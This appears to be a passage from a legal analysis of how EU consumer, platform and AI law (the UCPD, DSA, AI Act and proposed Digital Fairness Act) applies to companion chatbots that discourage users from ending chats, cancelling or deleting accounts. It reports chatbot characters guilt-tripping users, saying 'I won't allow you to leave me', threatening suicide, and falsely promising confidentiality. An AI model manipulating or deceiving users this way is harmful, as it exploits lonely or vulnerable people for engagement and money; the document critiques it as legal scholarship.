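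Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it told users that the chats would move so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories without interruption, and promised that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer. The reason for moving the chats is reasonable, because a character is a poor companion without its past conversations. The promise about minors helps only if the company knows who is under 18, so it may not protect a teenager who signed up with a false birth date.

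The arrangement resembles a negative option, except that the user gives up data instead of money. Her chats will be passed on unless she deletes her account before the sale closes, and deleting it means losing the character too. ROSCA doesn't apply because nobody is charging her for the transfer.

The deception test is much more useful here than for a plea at bedtime, because this dispute is about what a company told its customers. The attorneys general's central accusation is that Character.AI promised users it would never sell their data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company replies that its privacy policy permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The FTC brought a similar case in 2000, when it sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop that had promised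 never to share customers' information and then tried to sell it. Congress later provided for consumer privacy ombudsmen in bankruptcy cases, and the court has ordered the appointment of one for Character.AI.

During testing by two consumer groups, a chatbot character posing as a therapist also made a promise, saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The states cited this in a court filing, and Jones (2026) uses it in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* to argue for pausing the sale. Unlike "I need you", it is a checkable claim about what happens to a user's words, and it could easily affect what the user types.

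### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

Only the Italian fine establishes "concrete legal liability", although Mills says the Replika complaint and the Character.AI settlements do too. Companies that settle usually don't admit liability, and the FTC has not ruled on the complaint.

Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had told them too little about that use, and had not checked their ages adequately. The regulation requires companies to show that they handle personal data lawfully, so the authority did not need to prove that a character had misled anyone or put a value on harms such as lost sleep.

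The fine does not restrict what Replika's characters say when someone ends a conversation or address subscription cancellation. The same regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, which can help European users who close their accounts, but the Italian case did not depend on that right.

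## The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and emotional pressure

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) is the European Union's general law on how traders treat consumers, and every member state has written it into national law. It covers a company's conduct before, during and after a sale, so in principle it applies when a user ends a conversation, cancels a subscription or closes an account. The Digital Fairness Act, a proposed EU law on online consumer protection, is not yet in force, and the UCPD still applies.

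The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) avoids one difficulty the FTC would face over a chatbot's bedtime plea to keep talking, which is measuring the harm of lost sleep. Under Article 11, a court or authority can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proof that anyone suffered a loss, or that the company acted intentionally or carelessly. But unless the practice is on a blacklist, someone must show that it led consumers, or was likely to lead them, to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Cancelling a subscription is clearly such a decision, but lawyers disagree about whether staying in a chat is one.

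### Four tests, in order

A lawyer starts with the directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Three entries cover older forms of the same pressure. Traders may not give customers the impression that they can't leave the premises until they sign a contract. Traders also may not ignore a consumer's request to leave her home, or tell her that their job or livelihood is in jeopardy unless she buys. This last rule bans a guilt trip, so EU lawmakers already had emotional pressure in mind when they adopted the directive in 2005.

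A persona's farewell message fits none of the three entries. A chat window is neither premises nor a home visit, and a character that says it will be lonely is not claiming that anyone's job is at risk. Courts have little room to interpret the entries more broadly, because only a revision of the directive can change the list.

A ban on "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media is more promising. A Sciences Po law clinic tested three chatbots for BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) and found that Character.AI sent reminder emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity. The ban might apply if such messages continued after a user asked for them to stop, although the company could argue that a character's message isn't a solicitation. The ban would help only users who had already ended the conversation.

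The second test covers misleading practices. A company may not give false information or otherwise deceive consumers about matters such as the product's main characteristics, their legal rights or "the motives for the commercial practice". It also may not hide a commercial intent that isn't apparent from the context. If a character tells a user closing her account that her chats are gone forever, but the company keeps them, that is false information. A character saying "I need you" is a less clear case, but a lawyer could argue that it hides the company's motive for keeping her in the chat.

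Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, considers the rules on misleading practices more predictable than those on aggressive practices, partly because the former don't require a "significant" effect on the consumer. However, Esposito and Ferreira argue in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* that the misleading-practice rules don't suit addictive design, because people who know how it works remain hooked. This may be too pessimistic for farewell messages, since De Freitas and colleagues found that people who perceived a manipulative intent were less inclined to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

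The third test covers aggressive practices and has three elements. The company must use harassment, coercion or undue influence. This must significantly impair, or be likely to significantly impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct. It must also cause her, or be likely to cause her, to take a transactional decision she would not otherwise have taken. Article 9 lists what a court must consider when deciding whether the first element is present.

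| Factor in Article 9 | How it might arise in a companion app |
|---|---|
| Timing, location, nature or persistence | The character answers a third goodbye with another reason to stay |
| Threatening or abusive language or behaviour | The character threatens suicide if the user leaves |
| Exploiting a misfortune, or a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, that the trader knows about | The character brings up a bereavement that the user has confided |
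| Onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers to exercising rights under the contract, including ending it | The user has to answer the character's appeals before she can cancel |
| Threatening action that cannot legally be taken | The character says the company will keep charging her card after the contract ends |

The fourth factor matters most for ending a subscription. A notice period is a contractual barrier because the customer accepted it in the terms. If a customer has to argue with an AI character to cancel, a court could treat the argument as a non-contractual barrier, since it isn't in the terms, and ask whether it was disproportionate.

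A practice that matches one of these factors is not automatically banned, because it still has to satisfy all three elements. The list is also not exhaustive. Jakubek points out that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has also considered whether a practice left the consumer confused and uncomfortable. It did so in a Polish case about customers who signed phone contracts while a courier waited.

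The last test, the general clause, covers unfair practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. It bans conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, measured by honest market practice, good faith or both. A common practice isn't necessarily an honest one, so a companion-app company may not meet this standard just by showing that manipulative goodbyes are normal in its trade. In the farewell study, five of the six apps used them and one did not.

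### Is staying in a chat a transactional decision?

The directive defines a transactional decision as any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or exercise a contractual right. A decision not to act also counts. "Product" includes services, and the consolidated text published by the European Union (2026) expressly includes digital services and digital content.

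Ending a subscription easily fits this definition, because the customer is exercising a contractual right. Deciding not to cancel after a character pleads with her also fits, because she keeps the product. Closing an account resembles disposing of a product. But the definition doesn't mention using a product, and a user who stays in a chat for another ten minutes is only using something she already has.

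The Court of Justice has read the definition of "transactional decision" broadly. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) concerned a supermarket promotion for a laptop that a shopper could not find in the store. The Court held that the term covers decisions directly related to a purchase as well as the purchase itself, so the decision to enter the shop counted. Esposito and Ferreira rely on this ruling to argue that the directive also covers practices that capture people's attention, because a decision to use a platform often and for longer periods can be transactional.

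The European Commission took a similar view in the guidance it adopted on 17 December 2021. Jakubek reports that its examples of transactional decisions include continuing to use a service (for example, by scrolling through a feed), viewing advertising and clicking on a link. On this reading, a user makes a transactional decision when she stays because her AI companion has "one more thing" to say. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and Jakubek notes that national courts have continued to disagree about how broad the term is.

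The narrower reading has serious support. Article 1 defines the directive's purpose as dealing with practices that harm consumers' economic interests, and recital 7, part of the introductory text, excludes practices carried out primarily for purposes other than influencing transactional decisions. *Trento Sviluppo* also fits this reading, because a shopper enters a shop to buy something, whereas someone on a flat monthly plan who stays in a chat buys nothing more. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) contrast existing consumer directives, including this one, with the debate about the Digital Fairness Act, which they say is not confined to the economic side of consumer policy. Their project had support from companies including Apple, Snapchat and TikTok, but the directive's text supports them on this point.

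A company could also argue, less persuasively, that the plea is part of the product, like a line in a novel, and not a commercial practice. The directive covers any conduct directly connected with supplying a product, and a companion app supplies its service through the character's replies.

The answer may depend on how the app makes money. If it shows advertisements, a longer chat lets the company sell more advertising, and the Commission's guidance mentions decisions to view advertising. If it charges for messages beyond a daily allowance, staying can lead directly to a purchase, much as entering a shop can. The broad reading is convincing in both situations. It is hardest to defend for a flat-rate subscriber, who pays nothing more for an extra hour. The farewell study found that the needy and coercive lines made people more inclined to quit, which weakens the argument that the plea makes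 her more likely to renew.

Even on the broad reading, a short delay may not be enough to breach the directive. Under Recital 6, the directive protects consumers only from material effects, and some effects count as negligible. A court could accept that staying is a transactional decision and still find that a delay of 82 seconds, the longest in the farewell study, is negligible.

Proof of cause is less of a problem. Esposito and Ferreira concede that it is hard to measure how much addictive design changes behaviour. The research they cite found that social media had negative effects on about 10–15% of teenagers, positive effects on a similar share, and little or no effect on most. They add that nobody has explained how to turn such findings into a legal conclusion about the average consumer. The farewell study, however, was an experiment, so the extra time can be attributed to the message.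 A court would still have to use its own judgement, because recital 18 describes the average-consumer test as "not a statistical test".

### The average consumer and the lonely one

Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A company could reasonably argue that such a person knows that a chatbot doesn't need her and that she can close the app, but the Court of Justice does not expect average consumers to be perfectly rational.

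In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court considered an Italian lender that offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. According to Jakubek, the Court accepted that cognitive biases and other limits can affect an average consumer's decisions. But it held that a practice exploiting those limits is unlawful only if its effect is serious enough, and it did not explain how serious the effect must be. Under this approach, a company can't defeat a claim just by saying that a sensible person would have ignored the plea, and an authority can't win just by showing that the plea exploited curiosity or good manners.

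The directive has two further standards for people who differ from the average consumer. If a company directs a practice at a particular group, courts look at its effect on the average member of that group. Some practices are likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Courts judge these practices from the perspective of those people if they form a clearly identifiable group and the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect.

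Loneliness isn't on that list. The Sciences Po clinic argues that companion companies target people's loneliness and their wish to be heard, but the groups it names as vulnerable are minors, people who face discrimination and people with mental health problems. A healthy 40-year-old with few friends belongs to none of them. The Commission's guidance is more flexible and treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2022). On that view, someone could be vulnerable the week after a divorce but not a year later. This is difficult to reconcile with a rule about "clearly identifiable" groups. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, likewise found significant barriers to using EU consumer law against such exploitation.

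The standard for a targeted group seems to suit a lonely long-term user better, because it doesn't require anyone to diagnose her or show that she is unusually credulous. The company's marketing can identify the group. Replika, for example, presents itself as "the AI companion who cares" and as a friend who is always there. A court could ask how the average person who uses such an app for companionship would react to a plea, and that person may well be attached to the character. The company would reply that it advertises to everyone, though its usage records might show otherwise.

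The choice of standard could also depend on the type of message. The "one more thing" line worked on people with no attachment to the chatbot, so an authority could challenge it under the average-consumer standard. If De Freitas is right that appeals to guilt work better on people who are already attached, an authority could assess the full effect of those appeals only under a standard based on such people.

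Esposito and Ferreira would avoid much of this sorting. They argue that everyone has weaknesses that digital design can exploit, so the law should assume that the average consumer has them too. Busch and colleagues favour a milder approach that keeps the benchmark but has courts consider a person's situation and how digital services are built. Either approach would help a lonely user without requiring her to prove that she differs from other consumers.

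### Does attachment give a company power?

The directive defines only one of the three forms of aggression, undue influence. It means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. A lender has this kind of power over a borrower who has fallen behind on repayments, because it can make her life worse if she refuses its demands.

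Affection alone doesn't seem to give a company power over consumers, since readers can love a series of novels without the publisher gaining any power over them. A companion company has more control than a publisher because it decides what the character remembers, how warmly it behaves and whether it continues to exist. Users also can't usually move their companion to a rival app the way they can move their money to another bank.

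How much power this gives the company depends on which exit the user wants.

A user who ends a conversation loses very little, because the character will still be there later. The company can make the goodbye unpleasant but can't easily punish the user for leaving. An isolated plea to stay therefore looks more like pressure from a company with little power over the user. The argument that the company does have such power is stronger if the character has turned cold after earlier goodbyes or has blocked the user, who then has reason to expect a penalty for leaving.

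When a user ends a subscription, the company may be able to change the user's relationship with the character. The Sciences Po clinic found that Replika's free version offered the character only as a friend, while the roles of girlfriend, husband, sibling and mentor required payment. A subscriber who stops paying could presumably see her husband turn back into a friend, which would give the company a real hold over someone who takes the relationship seriously.

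A user who closes her account loses the AI character altogether. The company's power over her is greatest at this point, but having that power isn't unlawful. A plain notice that deletion is permanent gives her information she needs. If the character begs her not to delete it, the company is using her fear of that loss to pressure her, which is much closer to exploitation.

The company could still argue that a user who knows exactly what she will lose has made an informed decision, however sad it makes her. But the definition concerns her *ability* to make such a decision, and someone can have all the facts and still be too distressed to weigh them. An authority would have a stronger case if the company had also used what it knew about her. If she had told the character that her mother had just died, and it answered her request to cancel with "You can't lose me too", that would engage the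 Article 9 factor on exploiting a misfortune, although the company might deny being "aware" of something that only its software had processed.

Esposito and Ferreira conclude that addictive design on social media amounts to undue influence, even over average consumers. Their argument concerns systems that use large amounts of data to build habits over time, so it applies more readily to an AI companion that adapts to its user over months than to a stock line such as "You're leaving already?"

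### The bot that refused to let a user go

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests that a chatbot may breach the directive by manipulating people into spending more time on an app than they consciously choose to. His main example comes from Claire Boine, a law scholar who described her experience with Replika in 2023. When she wanted to delete the app, the character told her, "No you can't leave me. I won't allow you to leave me." On another occasion, it sent her a blurred sexual image and encouraged her to subscribe to see it.

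Krook treats the refusal as emotional manipulation that could materially distort a consumer's behaviour, but he doesn't apply the directive's tests one by one. A transactional decision is easier to establish here than when a user says goodnight. Boine was deciding whether to keep the product, and the directive's definition covers that decision even without the Commission's guidance. (Deleting an app doesn't necessarily close the account or stop the payments, but it is still a decision to give up the product.) The wording of the refusal is also arguably threatening, which is one of the Article 9 factors.

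It would be harder to show that the reply significantly impaired her freedom of choice. The character could not stop her, and the average consumer presumably knows that. One researcher's experience also can't show how an attached user would react. The blurred image is the stronger example because it leads straight to a purchase. The same tactic appears in the American complaint against Replika.

The Sciences Po clinic is more pessimistic about the directive than Krook, concluding that it has limited use against companion apps because it doesn't cover manipulative design. This conclusion is too strong for subscriptions, since Article 9 expressly mentions barriers to ending a contract, and the Commission's guidance applies the directive to dark patterns whether or not the company intended them. The criticism is fairer for conversations, where the directive's application depends on a disputed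 definition. The clinic's tests, which lasted six weeks, don't resolve the matter. The clinic recorded invitations to subscribe at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement on Replika, but its report does not describe a test of how the characters responded to a goodbye or a cancellation.

No national court or consumer authority appears to have ruled on whether chatbot messages that discourage users from leaving breach the directive, although a decision in one of the 27 countries that enforce it could go unnoticed elsewhere. Jakubek finds very little case law applying the directive to dark patterns of any kind. Italy fined Replika's owner under data-protection law rather than the directive.

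## The Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the gaps between them

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) bans manipulative interface design on online platforms, and its AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither ban requires a transactional decision, the element that makes the UCPD so hard to apply to a character's plea for the user to stay. In principle, both could protect someone who is ending a conversation, cancelling a subscription or closing an account. In practice, the DSA's ban doesn't cover a private companion app, and few farewell messages are likely to cause enough harm to fall under the AI Act's ban.

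### The DSA's ban on manipulative design

Article 25 of the DSA bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Stopping a chat is a decision even when no money depends on it. The company doesn't have to intend the effect, because Recital 67, in the text published by the Council of the EU, covers practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect".

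This wording suits chatbots fairly well. The DSA counts any software, including apps, as an interface, and recital 67 mentions an interface's "functionalities" as well as its structure and design. A chat window's main function is to reply to the user, so a company would struggle to argue that a character's pleas were unrelated to how the company operated the interface.

The article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 25*, names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines. They include making a service harder to terminate than to join and repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. The second is similar to an AI character answering a user's third goodbye with "Are you sure?" These practices are topics for guidance and not separate bans, so a slow cancellation process is banned only if it meets the article's general test. But according to recital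 67, the ban should include cancellation that is "significantly more cumbersome" than signing up.

Free services can also make accounts hard to close. In an exploratory study for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, Mohanlal (2025) found that Facebook made it "extremely complicated" to delete an account, and classed this as a roach motel.

Article 25's ban doesn't apply to practices "covered by" the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation, which removes much of the protection it seems to offer. Suppose a site for AI characters makes a paying subscriber argue with her favourite character before she can cancel. The UCPD already deals with disproportionate barriers to ending a contract, so Article 25 probably doesn't apply, even though it lists difficult termination as an example.

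If she is only saying goodnight, the answer depends on whether staying in a chat is a transactional decision, which is disputed. A company that convinces a court it is not may escape the UCPD, but it then has a weaker claim to the exception in Article 25. It would have to argue that the UCPD "covers" every commercial practice aimed at consumers, including practices the UCPD allows. Article 25 would then give consumers very little protection, which is a good reason to doubt that reading.

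### Which chatbots are online platforms

Article 25 covers only online platforms. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines these as hosting services that store information and disseminate it to the public at a user's request. "To the public" means to a potentially unlimited number of people, which excludes email and private messaging. The definition also excludes services where publishing is a minor feature that can't work separately, such as an online newspaper with a comments section. Most small companies that run platforms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover or assets, are exempt.

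A companion app in which one user talks privately to one character is not an online platform under the Digital Services Act, because the company stores what the user types but she hasn't asked it to show her words to anyone else. Article 25 of the Act applies only to online platforms, so it doesn't stop the app from trying to make her feel guilty when she says goodnight, or from hiding the button that deletes her account.

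A site such as Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, is probably a platform. The name, description and personality that a user writes for a character are information, and the site makes them available to everyone at that user's request. The catalogue of characters is hardly a minor feature, since people use it to choose whom to talk to.

It is less clear whether the ban extends from the catalogue to the private chats. Under recital 15, when a company provides several services and the DSA covers only some of them, the rules apply only to those. The company could argue that its catalogue is a platform and each chat is a separate private service. A regulator could answer that users find the character and talk to it in the same app, and that the chat is the only reason to publish a character. The regulator's argument seems better, but no court appears to have decided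 the point. Obstacles to closing the account are easier to bring under the ban, because one account gives access to both the catalogue and the chats. Character.AI's deletion pop-up about "the love that we shared" would be a natural test, unless the UCPD applied instead of Article 25.

The case for applying the DSA's platform rules is stronger for a chatbot built into a social network, because the network is plainly a platform. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion about ChatGPT "would have been different" if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The remark is anonymous and concerns only classification, so it doesn't establish that Article 25 covers all of Grok's replies in a private chat.

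### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit and Roblox "very large online platforms", the two categories of service with the DSA's strictest duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for both categories, and have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service designated in either category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

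ChatGPT's designation as a search engine means it now has to meet some of the EU's strictest rules for online services, but not Article 25's ban on manipulative design, which covers platforms and not search engines. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that Reddit and Roblox qualified as platforms because their users disseminate content there. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because it offers custom applications. If the Commission agreed and also classed it as a platform, Article 25 would apply.

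The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", meaning only that it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only part of its European audience. They leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function.

OpenAI may still have to examine how ChatGPT behaves when people try to leave. Article 34 requires very large services to assess the "systemic risks" of their design and "related systems", including serious harm to users' mental well-being, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They add that OpenAI must include its advertising system in the assessment, just weeks after it announced advertising in ChatGPT across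 Europe. Advertising rewards longer chats, so the assessment would be incomplete without looking at how ChatGPT responds when users say goodbye.

No dedicated companion app has had to make such an assessment. Even Character.AI's total audience is far below the EU threshold.

### How the Commission argued against TikTok

The case against TikTok shows how the Commission might apply these duties to a service that is hard to stop using. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Leaving TikTok is similar to ending a conversation with a chatbot, since the user only has to close the app.

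The DSA does not directly ban addictive design, as IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* points out. The Commission relied instead on TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Its screen-time tools didn't seem to work because users could easily dismiss them. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and risk reports, scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends content.

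Under this approach, the Commission must show that the company overlooked or failed to reduce a serious risk, but need not show that a particular feature kept a particular person from leaving. It can demand the company's records as evidence. For a chatbot, those records might include how often users are still typing half an hour after saying goodnight.

Further preliminary findings followed in July on the protection of minors, and on 6 November on "rabbit holes", in which the app keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds a basic flaw in TikTok's defence. The company rated the remaining risk as medium partly because it had removed videos that broke its rules, but a rabbit hole can consist entirely of videos that the rules allow. A chatbot company could make the same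 mistake by counting the abusive messages it had blocked while ignoring thousands of permitted messages that plead with users to stay.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). It rejected the November findings too. The Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. The Commission appears not to have made a final decision by early December 2026. It has also reached preliminary findings on addictive design against Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

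The Commission has made some use of Article 25. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several DSA breaches, including a blue checkmark that misled users about whether accounts were verified. The case did not concern closing an account.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act applies to private companions as well as platforms, whatever their size. Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, contains two relevant bans.

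The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The system must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

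The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but like the ban on such techniques, it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness is hard to fit into the last category because it differs from the examples in the Act's introductory text, which are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

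The Commission's guidelines on these bans, adopted on 4 February 2025, are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). According to the law firm Freshfields, they describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence behaviour or objectively aimed at doing so, while incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The firm's closest example to a companion is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a user's friend or relative. A companion persona usually presents itself as a new friend rather than someone the user already knows, so the example doesn't settle whether its expressions of need are deceptive.

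The distinction between purposeful and incidental manipulation could matter a great deal. If a company told its model to sound hurt when users leave, or tested several farewell messages and chose the one that kept users in the conversation longest, the technique was purposeful. If the model learned the pattern from romantic fiction in its training data, the company would call it incidental. That excuse should weaken once the company has seen the messages and left them in place.

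### Why an ordinary guilt trip falls short

Even if the company deliberately wrote a line such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", it would be hard to show that it had appreciably impaired people's ability to decide. In the farewell experiment, a line of this kind delayed people by less than half a minute, which would be even harder to call significant harm.

Repetition could change this, because under the Act's introductory text, harm can accumulate over time. A companion that keeps a 14-year-old up past midnight on most school nights could damage her health, and her age would make the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities relevant. An authority would still need evidence that the character's pleas, and not just her enjoyment of the conversation, kept her up.

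Some attempts to keep a user would probably be unlawful even if made only once. Examples are a character telling a user in a mental-health crisis that it will die if she logs off to call a doctor, or a company using risk scores to find its most fragile users and having its characters press them harder to stay. The harm could be financial if a persona pressured a user known to be in debt into keeping a subscription she couldn't afford. When a user is closing her account, a threat of suicide like the one the Character.AI user received could cause serious psychological harm, particularly if she is already unwell.

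The AI Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The notice may make it easier to leave by reminding users that they won't hurt anyone's feelings. But the woman who received that threat already knew she was talking to an AI.

### What each law leaves uncovered

Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* describes the DSA and the AI Act as "narrow by design" and notes that chatbots have minimal obligations under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. The gaps vary with the type of product and the type of exit.

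| Rule | Products left out | Exits left out |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 25 | Private companions, ChatGPT under its present label, most small companies, and possibly private chats on character sites | Ending a subscription, and other exits where the UCPD or data-protection law already covers the obstacle |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Services that the Commission has not designated as very large, including all dedicated companion apps so far | None by name, but the duties concern risks across the whole service and not one user's attempt to leave |
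| AI Act Article 5 | None because of size or type | Any exit where the pressure is unlikely to cause significant harm |

A user saying goodnight to a private AI companion has the least protection. The DSA's design ban doesn't cover the app, the AI Act doesn't cover a short delay in leaving, and the UCPD helps only if staying in a chat counts as a transactional decision. The same user would have a better claim if the character were on a site where users publish characters, even though its plea to stay and the effect on the user would be identical. Protection under the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would not depend on whether the app is a platform.

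## The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA), proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the UCPD, re-enact its rules and add new ones on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and contracts. It would affect all three kinds of exit, but the biggest change would be for someone who is only ending a conversation. Under the UCPD, a company can argue that a chatbot's plea for a user to stay is lawful because staying in a chat is not a transactional decision, an argument the DFA would largely remove.

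The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, have yet to take positions on the proposed DFA and can rewrite any part of it. Until a new law applies, the UCPD stays in force.

### One law instead of 27

The UCPD is a directive, so each member state has its own version. The DFA would be a regulation, which courts and authorities apply directly. The UCPD's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist would carry over. If a chatbot persona made a subscriber argue before cancelling, the subscriber could still rely on the rule against disproportionate barriers to ending a contract.

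The new material is a chapter on "digital fairness". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an article-by-article commentary, counts nearly twenty fairly specific obligations in the chapter. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaching any of them would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence or an effect on the average consumer's decisions.

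The Commission published two other proposals with the DFA. One would amend the EU's rules on electronic privacy and the Consumer Rights Directive, which sets out the withdrawal function. The other would change how consumer authorities work together across borders.

### When staying becomes a decision

Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Suppose a woman on a flat monthly plan says goodnight to her AI companion, reads its plea for her to stay, and keeps chatting for another half-hour. She would have made a transactional decision, and the company could no longer defeat a claim just by pointing out that she had bought nothing.

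The UCPD's other requirements would carry over, though, so the company could still argue that the delay was too short to matter.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That figure covers the whole proposal, so it doesn't give a value for an hour of unwanted chat. The Commission's explanatory memorandum also mentions risks to mental and physical wellbeing as well as to economic interests. Together, the two documents would make a purely financial reading of the new law harder to defend.

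*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 3(3) as a clarification that consolidates earlier interpretations of the UCPD. If the article clarifies the UCPD's definition of a transactional decision, authorities can cite it in support of the broad reading in cases brought before any new law applies. If it extends the definition, companies can cite it in those cases as a sign that the UCPD doesn't cover staying in a chat. The drafting history gives companies some support, since BHRRC's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* includes "broadening the definition" among the measures the Commission was considering in early 2025.

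### Loneliness and grave misfortune

The UCPD's list of vulnerable consumers covers infirmity, age and credulity but not loneliness. Article 5(3) of the DFA would replace infirmity with disability and add any particular misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. The addition comes from the existing rule on aggressive practices, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable.

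The new wording would probably cover a user whose mother has just died, but it might not cover a healthy 40-year-old with few friends, because a court would have to find his loneliness grave enough to impair his judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that exhaustion, financial pressure, distress and loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these weaknesses from behaviour. The gravity requirement would leave many such people under the average-consumer standard, although a companion app often has more information about their state of mind than their friends do.

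### The plea as interface design

Article 10 would bar traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Most of this wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA, which covers only online platforms. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including one that runs a private companion app.

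The DFA would also take over cases that Article 25 might cover today. Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the UCPD, and the proposal would replace references to the UCPD with references to the DFA. Once staying in a chat counts as a transactional decision, a plea to keep chatting on a site such as Character.AI would probably fall under the DFA instead of Article 25. Users would lose little because the two bans are so similar.

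Article 25, however, protects people's ability to make free and informed decisions, while the last part of Article 10 refers to economic behaviour. A company could argue that the word "otherwise" limits the entire ban to economic behaviour, and that saying goodnight is not economic behaviour. Article 3(3) weakens that argument but doesn't defeat it, since the two articles use different terms.

Whether a persona's reply counts as interface design depends partly on how it was produced, much as the AI Act's ban depends on whether manipulation is purposeful. A company that writes or selects its characters' farewell messages has designed any plea in them, in the ordinary sense. If the model produces a plea unprompted, the company can argue that the interface is only the chat window, not the words in it. But Article 10 would also cover *operating* an interface, and in a chat product the replies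 are most of what the user interacts with. The farewell study found manipulative replies to more than half of all goodbyes on PolyBuzz and Talkie, which looks much more like a way of operating an interface than one odd sentence in a thousand conversations would.

A new part of the DFA's annex would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. Among them, Domínguez de Olazábal lists fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. An authority would not have to prove that a banned design affected anyone's choice.

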